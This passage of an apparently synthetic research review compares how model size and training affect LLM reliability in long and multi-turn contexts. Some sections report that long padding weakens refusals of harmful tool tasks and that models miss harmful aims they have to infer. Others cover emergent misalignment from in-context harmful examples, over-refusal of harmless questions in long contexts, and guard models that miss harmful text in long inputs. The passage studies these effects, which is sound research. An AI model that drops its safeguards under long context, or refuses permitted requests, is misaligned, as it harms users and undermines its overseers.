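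Laban and Hayashi split this loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability is the gap between that score and the 10th-percentile score. A model that scores 90 in its good runs and 40 in its bad ones has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 50. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%.

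Stronger models were more reliable only when they received the whole instruction at once. In that setting, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest aptitude and the lowest unreliability, while Llama 3.1 8B and the 13B version of OLMo 2 had the lowest aptitude and the highest unreliability. When the instruction was spread over several turns, all the models were similarly unreliable, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. The stronger models also did not keep a clearly larger share of their average scores. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% and Llama 3.3 70B kept 64.2%, while GPT-4o mini kept 56.2% and GPT-4o kept 57.9%.

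The ranking of two models reversed on one task, calling software tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3%, below Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 82.9% to 45.5%. Size is unlikely to be the reason, since Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 95.0% to 71.0%.

The length of the conversation also seems to matter little. In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split the same 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both became much less reliable with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made no major difference. In terms of R(N, L), the loss of reliability came from splitting the instructions at all, not from the amount of context.

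Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that larger models cannot solve this problem. They say that users leave out part of what they mean and the model fills the gap with what an average user would want, so a larger model only gets better at guessing what the average user wants. As evidence, they cite Laban and Hayashi's results, which they describe as a constant degradation of about 60% across model sizes. They misread the figure, which is roughly the share of the score that the models kept.

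A deeper problem with the argument is that it treats the necessary information as missing from the conversation. By the end of a failed conversation in this test, the simulated user has revealed every piece, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message. Liu and colleagues also recovered 20 to 24 points by having a language model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using general guidelines drawn from earlier conversations. Much of the information was therefore already in the context, and a better model might learn to use it without help.

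Their experiments count against the optimistic view more than their theory does. GPT-4o mini fell from 86.9% to 53.6% when the instructions arrived in pieces. GPT-5.2, a newer and more capable model, fell from about 91% to 48.5%, so it started ahead of GPT-4o mini and ended behind it. (Liu and colleagues give GPT-5.2's starting average as 92.7%, but their scores for the four tasks average 91.1%.) GPT-5.2 is presumably the larger model, but OpenAI publishes neither model's size.

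*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared model sizes within families. It tested 17 models, 15 of them open models from 1B to 72B parameters, on multiple-choice medical questions. In one version, the model saw all the options together. In the other, it first chose between the right answer and one wrong one, then was shown the remaining wrong options one per turn and could keep or change its answer each time. This multi-turn version counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer at the start and kept it throughout. The simulated user suggested alternatives without arguing for them, so this is a milder test than a sycophancy test, which checks whether a model gives in to a user who insists.

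On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 40.0% to 47.2% when the answer options came one at a time, while Gemma 3 27B's fell from 64.6% to 42.6%. The smaller model therefore finished ahead. The same happened on a second set of questions, although the 4B model gained less than a percentage point there. On a third set, of real clinical cases, both models lost accuracy and the 27B model stayed ahead.

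Part of the small model's gain probably comes from the format, because choosing between two options is easier than choosing among five. Guo and colleagues found that this simplification helped small models most, raising MedQA accuracy by 29% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and by 15% for the 72B version.

Other families don't repeat the Gemma pattern. Qwen 2.5 72B lost only 1.7 points on MedQA and stayed far ahead of its smaller versions, and GPT-5.2 lost less than 3 points on every set. Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B all fell to about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. Coin flips would produce almost exactly these scores, since a five-option question takes four decisions (a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right) and a four-option question takes three (1 in 8). The models may have been responding more to the test's format than to its medical content.

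Guo and colleagues also report that the largest models' scores fall most when every option is wrong and the right response is "none of the above". The size of those losses is doubtful because the starting scores listed for these questions are identical, to the decimal, to those for the ordinary questions, which is probably a copying error.

### Room to fall

A model that starts at 90% can lose more points than one that starts at 30%. If both keep 61% of their scores, the average that Laban and Hayashi found, the stronger model loses 35 points and the weaker one loses 12, but the stronger model still leads. This is pattern (c), an unequal decline, which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini also show.

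Laban and Hayashi suggest that their smaller models seemed as robust as the larger ones partly because the smaller models started with lower scores and had less room to fall. That would help explain a smaller loss in points, but their main comparison uses the percentage of the score lost, and a model that starts at 30% can lose 39% of its score as easily as one that starts at 90%. The explanation works better for unreliability, which is the difference in points between good and bad runs, so a model that scores 40 in its good runs cannot have a gap of 50.

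Larger models can lose more points because they start with higher scores, but this also cannot explain why a larger model would end up behind a smaller one. For that to happen, the larger model must keep a smaller share of its score. Llama 3.1 70B kept 60% of its score, while the 8B model kept 82%. The 70B model still kept a smaller share after accounting for the possibility that the 8B model was already close to the lowest score the test allows. If that floor is 25%, about what the 1B model scored at 32,000 tokens, the 70B model kept 38% of its margin above the floor and the 8B model kept 66%.

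In most of these results, larger and smaller models both decline but by different amounts, and in a few the lead changes hands. Larger models lost their lead in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, while in Qwen3 the 30B model gained one over the 4B model. Larger models usually start higher and often still lead at the longest length, so there is good reason to prefer them for long documents, but the evidence does not support the claim that scale prevents long-context failure. The best of the 11 models that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens was Qwen3 Next 80B, which uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, and even its accuracy fell from 94% at 32,000 tokens to 83%.

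## The view that training matters more than size

Two models of similar size can react to added context in opposite ways. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models go along with harmful aims that the context implies but never states. With almost no other text in the context, Qwen3 Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, responded safely 44% of the time. GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, did so 91% of the time. With 64,000 tokens of context, Qwen3 Next's safe response rate rose to 60%, while GPT-oss-120b's fell to 40%. The difference in size is unlikely to explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

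The notation R(N, L) leaves out how the developer trained the model. Developers often train larger models on newer data and longer documents, and post-train them differently. On the view that training matters more than size, these differences cause much of the apparent effect of N. If so, a developer could make a model of any size more or less responsive to its context by training it differently.

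### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

The best-controlled evidence comes from comparing versions of one model that have the same number of parameters but were trained differently. Google made Flan-PaLM by training PaLM further on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, a process called instruction tuning. In the flipped-label test of *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, the large PaLM models scored below chance, unlike the small ones. Instruction tuning removed this difference, since no size of Flan-PaLM scored below chance.

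Instruction tuning did not make the models worse at learning from examples in general. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the models' ability to learn from examples, but strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

A likely reason is that the examples in instruction tuning are redundant. If the prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, a model can answer from the instruction and its prior knowledge without using the examples. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, removed that shortcut. In symbol tuning, the prompt has no instruction and arbitrary symbols replace the labels, so the model can find the right symbol only by using the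 examples. The researchers used 22 public datasets and about 30,000 symbols, including numbers, strings of letters and unrelated words. They trained Flan-PaLM for 1,000 to 4,000 more steps, compared with 21,000 to 40,000 for its instruction tuning.

The symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels, yet the models became much better at following them. The researchers marked answers against the flipped labels this time, so a higher score means the model followed the examples more closely. Scores rose by 26.5 points at 8B, 33.7 at 62B and 34.0 at 540B. But the models started far below chance, and even after these gains they averaged no better than guessing, although they beat chance on some tasks. Symbol tuning therefore did more to weaken the prior than to make the models adopt the flipped labels.

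The results with arbitrary labels allow a direct comparison between training and size. Each score is an average over eleven tasks, with instructions in the prompt. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Before symbol tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 70.7% | 80.0% |

After symbol tuning, the 8B model slightly outperformed the original 62B model, and the 62B model slightly outperformed the original 540B model. A few thousand steps of training therefore improved performance about as much as an eightfold increase in size. Size still mattered, since each roughly eightfold increase in parameters added 9 to 15 points, both with and without symbol tuning.

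Instruction tuning has the same drawback in newer models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on tasks where a model has to adapt to its examples, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, where examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already has, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

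The loss is larger in NLL than in accuracy. On one set of survey answers, instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its NLL from 1.50 to 4.10, so the model gave much lower probabilities to the person's actual answers. Sorensen and colleagues then trained the base models on a wide range of tasks that require this kind of adaptation. As with symbol tuning, this different kind of post-training mostly avoided the loss. On new multiple-choice tasks, these models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2.

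Instruction tuning also changes how models treat false statements. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model was given a false sentence, such as one saying that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models then gave the false answer 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for the tuned models. Mostly the same attention heads resolved the conflict between the context and stored knowledge in both versions, so tuning had changed the heads' influence rather than replaced them.

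The difference between base and tuned models nearly disappeared when the falsehood came as a short, coherent passage with supporting details. The base models followed it at least 98% of the time and the tuned models 88% to 99%. The passage was longer as well as more persuasive, so the test cannot separate the effects of length and persuasiveness.

Different kinds of instruction tuning also have different effects. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that a model's reliance on its context first rises and then falls during instruction tuning, so the trend can reverse within one training run with no change in model size. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that tuning can weaken a model's use of user-supplied text. By contrast, *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*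 (2026) reports that tuning on examples with a supporting text makes models rely more on the supplied text and less on stored knowledge.

### The length of training documents

Developers train models on long documents to prepare them for long contexts, but this may make the models do worse when the context is missing or wrong. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) argues that a model can predict a fact either by storing it in its parameters or by reading it from earlier in the text. The more often the context supplies the fact during training, the less storing it improves the model's predictions, so the model may learn to rely on the context instead.

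A longer context never requires a model to store more information about a task, and it may allow the model to store less. To prove this, let I(k) be the least information about the task that a model must store to keep its average error below some limit when it reads k tokens. A model that reads a longer context of m tokens can always ignore the extra ones, so I(m) ≤ I(k). The proof does not show that training actually leads models to store less, which has to be tested by experiment.

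Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 million, 55 million, 259 million and 750 million parameters on long books. At each size, they varied the training window (the length of text a model sees at once in training) from 512 to 32,768 tokens, while keeping the total amount of text and the number of training steps the same. They then tested the models on short texts. Accuracy on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions peaked at a training window of about 2,048 tokens, and next-word prediction was best at about 8,192. Performance declined beyond those points at all four sizes.

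To check whether length itself was the cause, they repeated the experiment on the two smallest models, filling each window with unrelated 512-token chunks. Next-word prediction then neither improved nor declined as the window grew. Both effects therefore depend on having useful text far back in the window.

The best window also grew with the length of the test items. It was 512 tokens for a test set averaging 28 tokens per item, and 8,192 for one averaging 504. Part of the decline may therefore come from a mismatch between training and test lengths rather than from facts the model failed to store.

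All the tests used short texts, so they measured the harm from long training windows on short inputs but not any benefit on long ones. If long windows do help there, the curves of two models of the same size could cross, with one model better at short contexts and the other at long ones. Kaplan and colleagues saw a similar crossing between models trained on 8 and 1,024 tokens.

Longer context windows may also make released models perform worse on standard tests. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long-context and short-context versions of two open families, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Olmo 3, at sizes from 3.8B to 32B parameters. The long-context version was significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. However, the long-context versions had received additional training, so the context window was not the only difference.

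Their fine-tuning experiment controls the training better. They trained five sizes of Qwen3 on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight short documents, about 200 tokens in total. The documents came from another subject in one version, and were relevant and supported the correct answer in the other. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of test, first after training with irrelevant documents, then after training with relevant ones.

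| Qwen3 model | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28.6% → 23.2% | 47.7% → 73.8% | 25.6% → 8.9% |
| 1.7B | 40.6% → 37.0% | 68.5% → 79.6% | 32.2% → 17.7% |
| 4B | 54.4% → 49.1% | 81.2% → 87.8% | 39.0% → 22.3% |
| 8B | 57.6% → 55.9% | 84.1% → 89.7% | 41.5% → 23.5% |
| 14B | 64.7% → 58.4% | 86.3% → 89.8% | 43.0% → 28.5% |

Training with relevant documents helped every model when the test documents were right and hurt every model when the documents were absent or wrong. With misleading documents, the loss was 14 to 18 points at every size, with no clear trend. The 14B model trained on relevant documents resisted misleading documents barely better than the 0.6B model trained on irrelevant ones (28.5% against 25.6%), despite having 23 times as many parameters.

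This is strong evidence that training can matter as much as a large difference in size. It is not evidence about context length, because every training question came with the same number of documents. The relevant documents in the training data were also never wrong, so training encouraged the models to rely on them.

### Refusals in long contexts

Tests of refusals compare models from different developers, so they show how widely models differ but not why. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, asked four models to carry out harmful tasks with software tools, adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding. These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

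| Model | Context window | Refusal rate as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high |

(The paper gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast. Its abstract has the rate falling to about 10%, while the main text describes it as halving.)

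Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the added refusals. The models also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. The researchers also accessed the models through outside services, which may have had their own safety filters.

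Refusals can also rise on harmless questions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions based on a false assumption, which a good answer would correct. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% by 512,000. A rise in refusals on harmful requests may therefore reflect a general failure to answer in long contexts rather than better recognition of harm.

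Even if the refusals were all genuine, the four models in *When Refusals Fail* would be weak evidence for the training view, because they differ in size and developer as well as training. Someone who thinks size is the cause could point out that GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its series, was the one whose refusals clearly rose.

Fu and colleagues tested more models, 15 in all, with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. When the context stated a harmful aim openly, the average share of safe responses fell only from 100% to 95% as the context grew. When the models had to infer the aim, the average share fell from 52–60% with almost no other text to 40–45% at 64,000 tokens. The models were good at inferring harmless aims in the same way, so failure to find the information was probably not the main problem. More reasoning before the answer led to more refusals but did not close the gap.

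At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave a safe response to inferred aims 78% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 6%. Most models became less safe as the context grew, but Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 8% to 22%, and Qwen3 Next also improved.

Models also differ in how far the effect of bad examples in the context spreads to other subjects. In emergent misalignment, examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area lead a model to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports. They presented the same text either as examples of how the assistant answers or as documents to consult.

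Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice was presented as documents, but the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it was presented as examples. The gap was 11 points for Grok 4.1 with the financial advice, and several other models showed no gap. Both versions contained the same eight items, so the difference comes from framing, not length. The results also show that a finding from one developer's model may not hold for another's. Most of the models' sizes are unpublished, so size could be part of the reason.

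### Whether a size trend remains

One reply is that size has a real effect, but differences in training obscure it. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size lowers the long-context refusal rate by 5 percentage points on average, while differences in training move each model's rate up or down with a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone who compared two models from different developers, one ten times the size of the other, would then get the direction of the size effect wrong about 43% of the time. Variation between developers therefore does not show that size has no effect. To measure the effect of size, researchers need model families whose members differ only in size.

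Some families come close, including PaLM, whose larger versions followed flipped labels more. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, then tested them on facts from different positions in the training text. All the models were less accurate on later facts, which the paper attributes to reliance on the preceding text, and accuracy fell more steeply in the larger models.

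Fu and colleagues' results also include pairs from the same developer. These are the average shares of safe responses to inferred aims:

| Model | Almost no other text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 89% | 48% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% |

In the GPT-oss and Claude pairs, the larger model starts ahead but falls behind as the context grows, which is pattern (b). In the Gemini pair, the larger model stays ahead. The evidence is limited because the test used only 100 harmful requests, and Anthropic and Google do not publish their models' sizes or confirm that the models in each pair had the same training. Still, the two reversals are hard to explain by differences between developers.

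One weakness of the noise reply is its assumption that training shifts models' performance up or down without changing the size trend. In PaLM, instruction tuning removed the trend, since even the 540B version stopped following flipped labels. Symbol tuning lowered Flan-PaLM-8B's accuracy by 6 to 7 points when the labels had their usual meanings, but slightly raised the accuracy of the 62B and 540B models. Because the effect of training can depend on size, comparing models trained the same way shows the effect of size only for that kind of training. Results from base models may therefore be weak evidence about the heavily post-trained models that people use.

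*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* also reports opposite trends with model size. Uzunoglu and colleagues measured reliance on context as the difference between accuracy with supporting documents and accuracy with misleading ones. Training on relevant documents widened that gap by 42.8 points in Qwen3 0.6B but by only 18.0 in the 14B model, partly because the larger model already scored 86.3% with supporting documents and had little room to improve. Another experiment trained much smaller models, with 0.3 to 7.5 million parameters, on simple operations with strings of letters or binary digits. Among these models, reliance on the examples in context grew more in the larger ones.

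The experiment on long books comes closest to separating the effect of size from the effect of training, because it combines four model sizes with seven training windows and uses the same text throughout. But the largest model has only 750 million parameters and the test texts are short, so the experiment cannot show how size and training together affect a frontier model given a long context.

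## Does the harm come from the length of the context or from what fills it?

A longer conversation can make a model less reliable because there is more text to process and because that text is more likely to contain errors. One view based on size is that larger models use long contexts more reliably, in which case length itself should harm them less than it harms small models. The other is that larger models follow their context more closely, in which case errors in the context should harm them more. On the training view, both effects should depend more on training than on size. Tests with long documents usually change length and content together, but a few recent experiments vary only one of them.

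### The running-sum task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model first reads a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If the user gives "alarm" (88), then "coach" (−31), then "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

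Long tasks magnify small error rates. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It then completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H, and its success rate falls to s after

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For s = 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step lasts 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate lasts 693. A test of single steps would show the two models as almost equal. Sinha and colleagues call the 50% point the horizon length.

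They tested four sizes of Qwen3 (4B to 32B) and three of Gemma 3 (4B to 27B), and told the models to give the total without reasoning first. All except the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models in both families went longer before making a mistake, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, had made one in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

The error rate per turn started near zero and rose as the conversation went on, although a constant rate of 4.5% would produce the same result. The models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the arithmetic was not the problem. They had more trouble when they also had to keep track of a total.

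### Planted mistakes

As a conversation continues, the context gets longer and also fills up with the model's own mistakes. To find out which of these raises the error rate, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of their totals wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length is the same whatever the share of errors, so any difference in accuracy between an error-free history and a faulty one must come from content. If accuracy falls even with an error-free history, the likely cause is length.

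When the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm, but the harm was smaller in larger models. Three much larger models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), were almost perfect at turn 100. When the history contained errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, even in these three models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones.

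The paper's abstract says that scaling up a model does not reduce self-conditioning, while a figure caption says that scaling up increases it. The results clearly support the abstract, since errors in the history harmed even the largest models. The caption's claim depends on how one measures the harm, because the largest models have nearly 100% accuracy with an error-free history, so their accuracy can drop further.

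Self-conditioning is plausibly a side effect of in-context learning. A model that continues the pattern in its context will imitate a run of wrong totals as well as good examples. Sinha and colleagues point out that larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why size does not help here.

Large models may still be affected by length despite their near-perfect scores with a clean history, because a hundred turns of one word and one number probably come to only a few thousand tokens. On the longer inputs that Du and colleagues used, accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85%, even though the models could retrieve all the information they needed. It fell by a similar amount when that information stood immediately before the question. Asking the model to recite the relevant passages before solving the problem helped, perhaps because it turns a long problem into a short one.

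Other experiments on a model's own earlier answers give mixed evidence on size. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested two sizes of Gemma 2 on difficult science questions after several turns of wrong answers. After two wrong turns, accuracy on a question still correlated with accuracy on the same question without the errors (0.38 for the 2B model and 0.30 for the 9B). After ten, the correlations were 0.06 and −0.01, so a model's accuracy without the errors no longer predicted its accuracy with them. Size made little difference. Ten wrong turns also make the context longer than two do, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the errors.

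In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of content more strictly by changing only one token. Each model saw a question such as "Is chess a sport?" with a planted "Yes" or "No" presented as its own answer, then answered a related question such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong tested 22 open models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on 3,600 pairs of questions.

The planted answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question at every model size, with no steady trend as size increased. Among Qwen2.5 models, the average change was 14 percentage points at 0.5B, 22 at 1.5B, 7 at 32B and 12 at 72B. Qwen3-0.6B was an outlier at 71 points, while the change for larger Qwen3 models was 7 to 17 points.

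Training had a clearer effect, at least on the direction of the change. A planted "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in 93% of pairs in the base version of Mistral 7B, and in 48% in the instruction-tuned version. For one 4B version of Qwen3, changing the instructions at the start of the conversation was enough to change the direction. The share was 12% when the instructions asked the model to answer as a survey respondent and 81% when they described it as a helpful assistant. The test questions were mostly matters of judgement, and a single earlier answer is a much weaker influence than a hundred wrong totals. Still, it would be hard to predict from a model's size alone how its own words will affect its later answers.

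Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' annotated records of failed AI agent runs. They estimate that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). These figures are rough and based on judgement. They also don't show whether the agent repeated the mistake because it was in the context or would have made it anyway, since there is no version of each run without the early mistake to compare against.

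### What thinking changes

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before each reply, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier total was wrong.

They offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results, which trains it to solve the task instead of producing the most likely continuation. The other is that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. The thinking that Sinha and colleagues read did not refer back to earlier answers. Presumably the models added up the numbers again from the user's words, so a wrong total in the history would do no harm.

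There is some evidence for both the fresh start and reinforcement learning. Without any thinking, Gemma 3 12B did much better when it saw only the last few turns. This works for a running sum, where only the last total matters, but it would fail in a conversation where the user said something important much earlier. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning with less computation by inserting artificial errors into chains of reasoning and training models to spot and correct them. This helped little even on simple tasks, and models that caught an error often repeated it. Wu and colleagues think that models need to practise on their own mistakes, as they do in reinforcement learning.

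Gemma 3 models still conditioned on their earlier errors when the prompt told them to reason step by step and their reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context. Asking Gemma 3 to recheck its previous total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

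Thinking also greatly increases how many steps a model can carry out in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add up only a handful of numbers when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, managed more than 100. The two models are the same size, so the difference supports the training view. However, among models that reasoned, larger ones still had longer horizons than smaller ones in the same family, with ten words per turn.

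The cure has limits. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave thinking models a problem and a wrong solution to it, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. They took the problems from eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles, and kept only those that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows their results for three pairs of open models, averaged over the eight tests.

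| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Points lost | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 56.0% | 24.2% | 31.8 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.9% | 50.4% | 16.5 | 75% |
| Nemotron 7B | 59.3% | 42.0% | 17.4 | 71% |
| Nemotron 32B | 74.4% | 54.9% | 19.5 | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.3% | 29.4% | 22.9 | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.4% | 39.7% | 21.6 | 65% |

Cheng and colleagues write in one place that smaller models are harmed more and in another that scale does not help substantially. Both statements have some support. GPT-OSS 20B lost almost twice as many points as the 120B version, but in the other two pairs the losses were about equal. The larger model in every pair kept a larger share of its score and still scored higher, so this is another case of pattern (c). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested only on the contest mathematics. They lost at most about six points on any test with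 one wrong draft and nothing on some, but those tests had only 10 to 21 problems each.

The added length is unlikely to be the cause, because correct drafts generally raised accuracy. Most models still did worse when the prompt said outright that the draft was wrong, so the harm doesn't come simply from failing to notice that. Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of answers in the Game of 24, a test in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers. Answers written after reading a wrong draft resembled that draft more than fresh attempts did.

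Thinking seems to stop a model from continuing a pattern of mistakes, but it does not stop the model from being influenced by an argument it has read. In the running-sum task, the hundred wrong totals came with no working, so the model could ignore them and add up the numbers again. A single wrong draft solution is a full attempt at the problem the model has to solve, and the instructions tell the model to study it.

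Training can reduce this influence as well. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On one set of contest problems, its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. But it also made less use of correct drafts after the training.

### False statements and random words

Model size may help with one kind of bad content and not with another. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues test this in very short contexts by measuring contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word merely because it appeared in the context.

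Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Kukreja and colleagues recorded the logit of a word with and without a context in front of the question, and took the difference:

Δ = logit(word, with context) − logit(word, without context)

If Δ is 1 for one word and 0 for another, the first becomes e times (about 2.7 times) as likely relative to the second. The experiment used four kinds of context, each containing a distractor, a wrong word that might replace the right answer. For example, the right answer for the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" is "Berlin". The table shows the average Δ for distractors over millions of prompts, in the smallest and largest models of the Cerebras-GPT family.

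| Kind of context | Example | Distractor | Δ at 111M | Δ at 13B | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| Related | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
| Irrelevant | "The water is warm." | warm | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Random | "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

The exponents come from power laws fitted to seven model sizes. Each time the number of parameters doubles, the pull of a false statement falls by about 20% and the pull of a random word rises by about 16%. In Pythia, a second family of open models, the pull of false statements also fell, from 4.85 at 410M parameters to 2.06 at 12B, and the pull of random words also rose, from 1.68 to 2.78.

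Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the context and at rejecting statements that conflict with their stored knowledge. A false statement triggers both abilities, but rejection has the stronger effect. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the copying remains. This would explain why larger models can look more robust than smaller ones in some tests and less robust in others. It also fits the running-sum task, where a model has no stored knowledge of the correct total and so no basis for rejecting a wrong one.

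If the trends continue, the pull of random words will eventually exceed that of false statements. The two fitted lines for Cerebras-GPT meet at about 12.5 billion parameters, at the edge of the data, but the measured pull of false statements was still slightly stronger at 13B. Applying the exponents to the 13B measurements puts the crossing point at about 17 billion, larger than any model in the study. In Pythia, the two pulls were already nearly equal at 6.9B (2.34 and 2.36), and random words had the stronger pull at 12B. The crossing point therefore depends on the model family and the method of calculation, so extrapolating from it to a frontier model would be unwise.

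A stronger pull from the context also doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. With the random word "Calculator" in front of the question, the right answer still led that word by 5.54 logits in the 111M model and by 8.24 in the 13B model. The random word gained more in the large model, but the right answer had a much bigger lead before the word was added. With a false statement in front, the false answer led by 5.53 logits in the small model, while the right answer led by 1.03 in the large one. The larger model favoured the right answer more strongly in all four kinds of context. If reliability, R, is measured by how strongly a model favours the right answer, the larger model is more reliable throughout, and "worse with scale" in the paper's title refers only to how far the context moves the model.

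The extra copying would probably matter most where a model has no firm answer. But these contexts are at most a sentence long, and Kukreja and colleagues did not vary their length, so the study can't show whether the effect of random words grows when there are thousands of them. The study also covers only base models.

### Harmful text in harmless surroundings

Length can also do harm less directly, by making the important part of a context a smaller share of the whole. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied this in guard models, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. They tested 13 guards, two of them at two levels of strictness.

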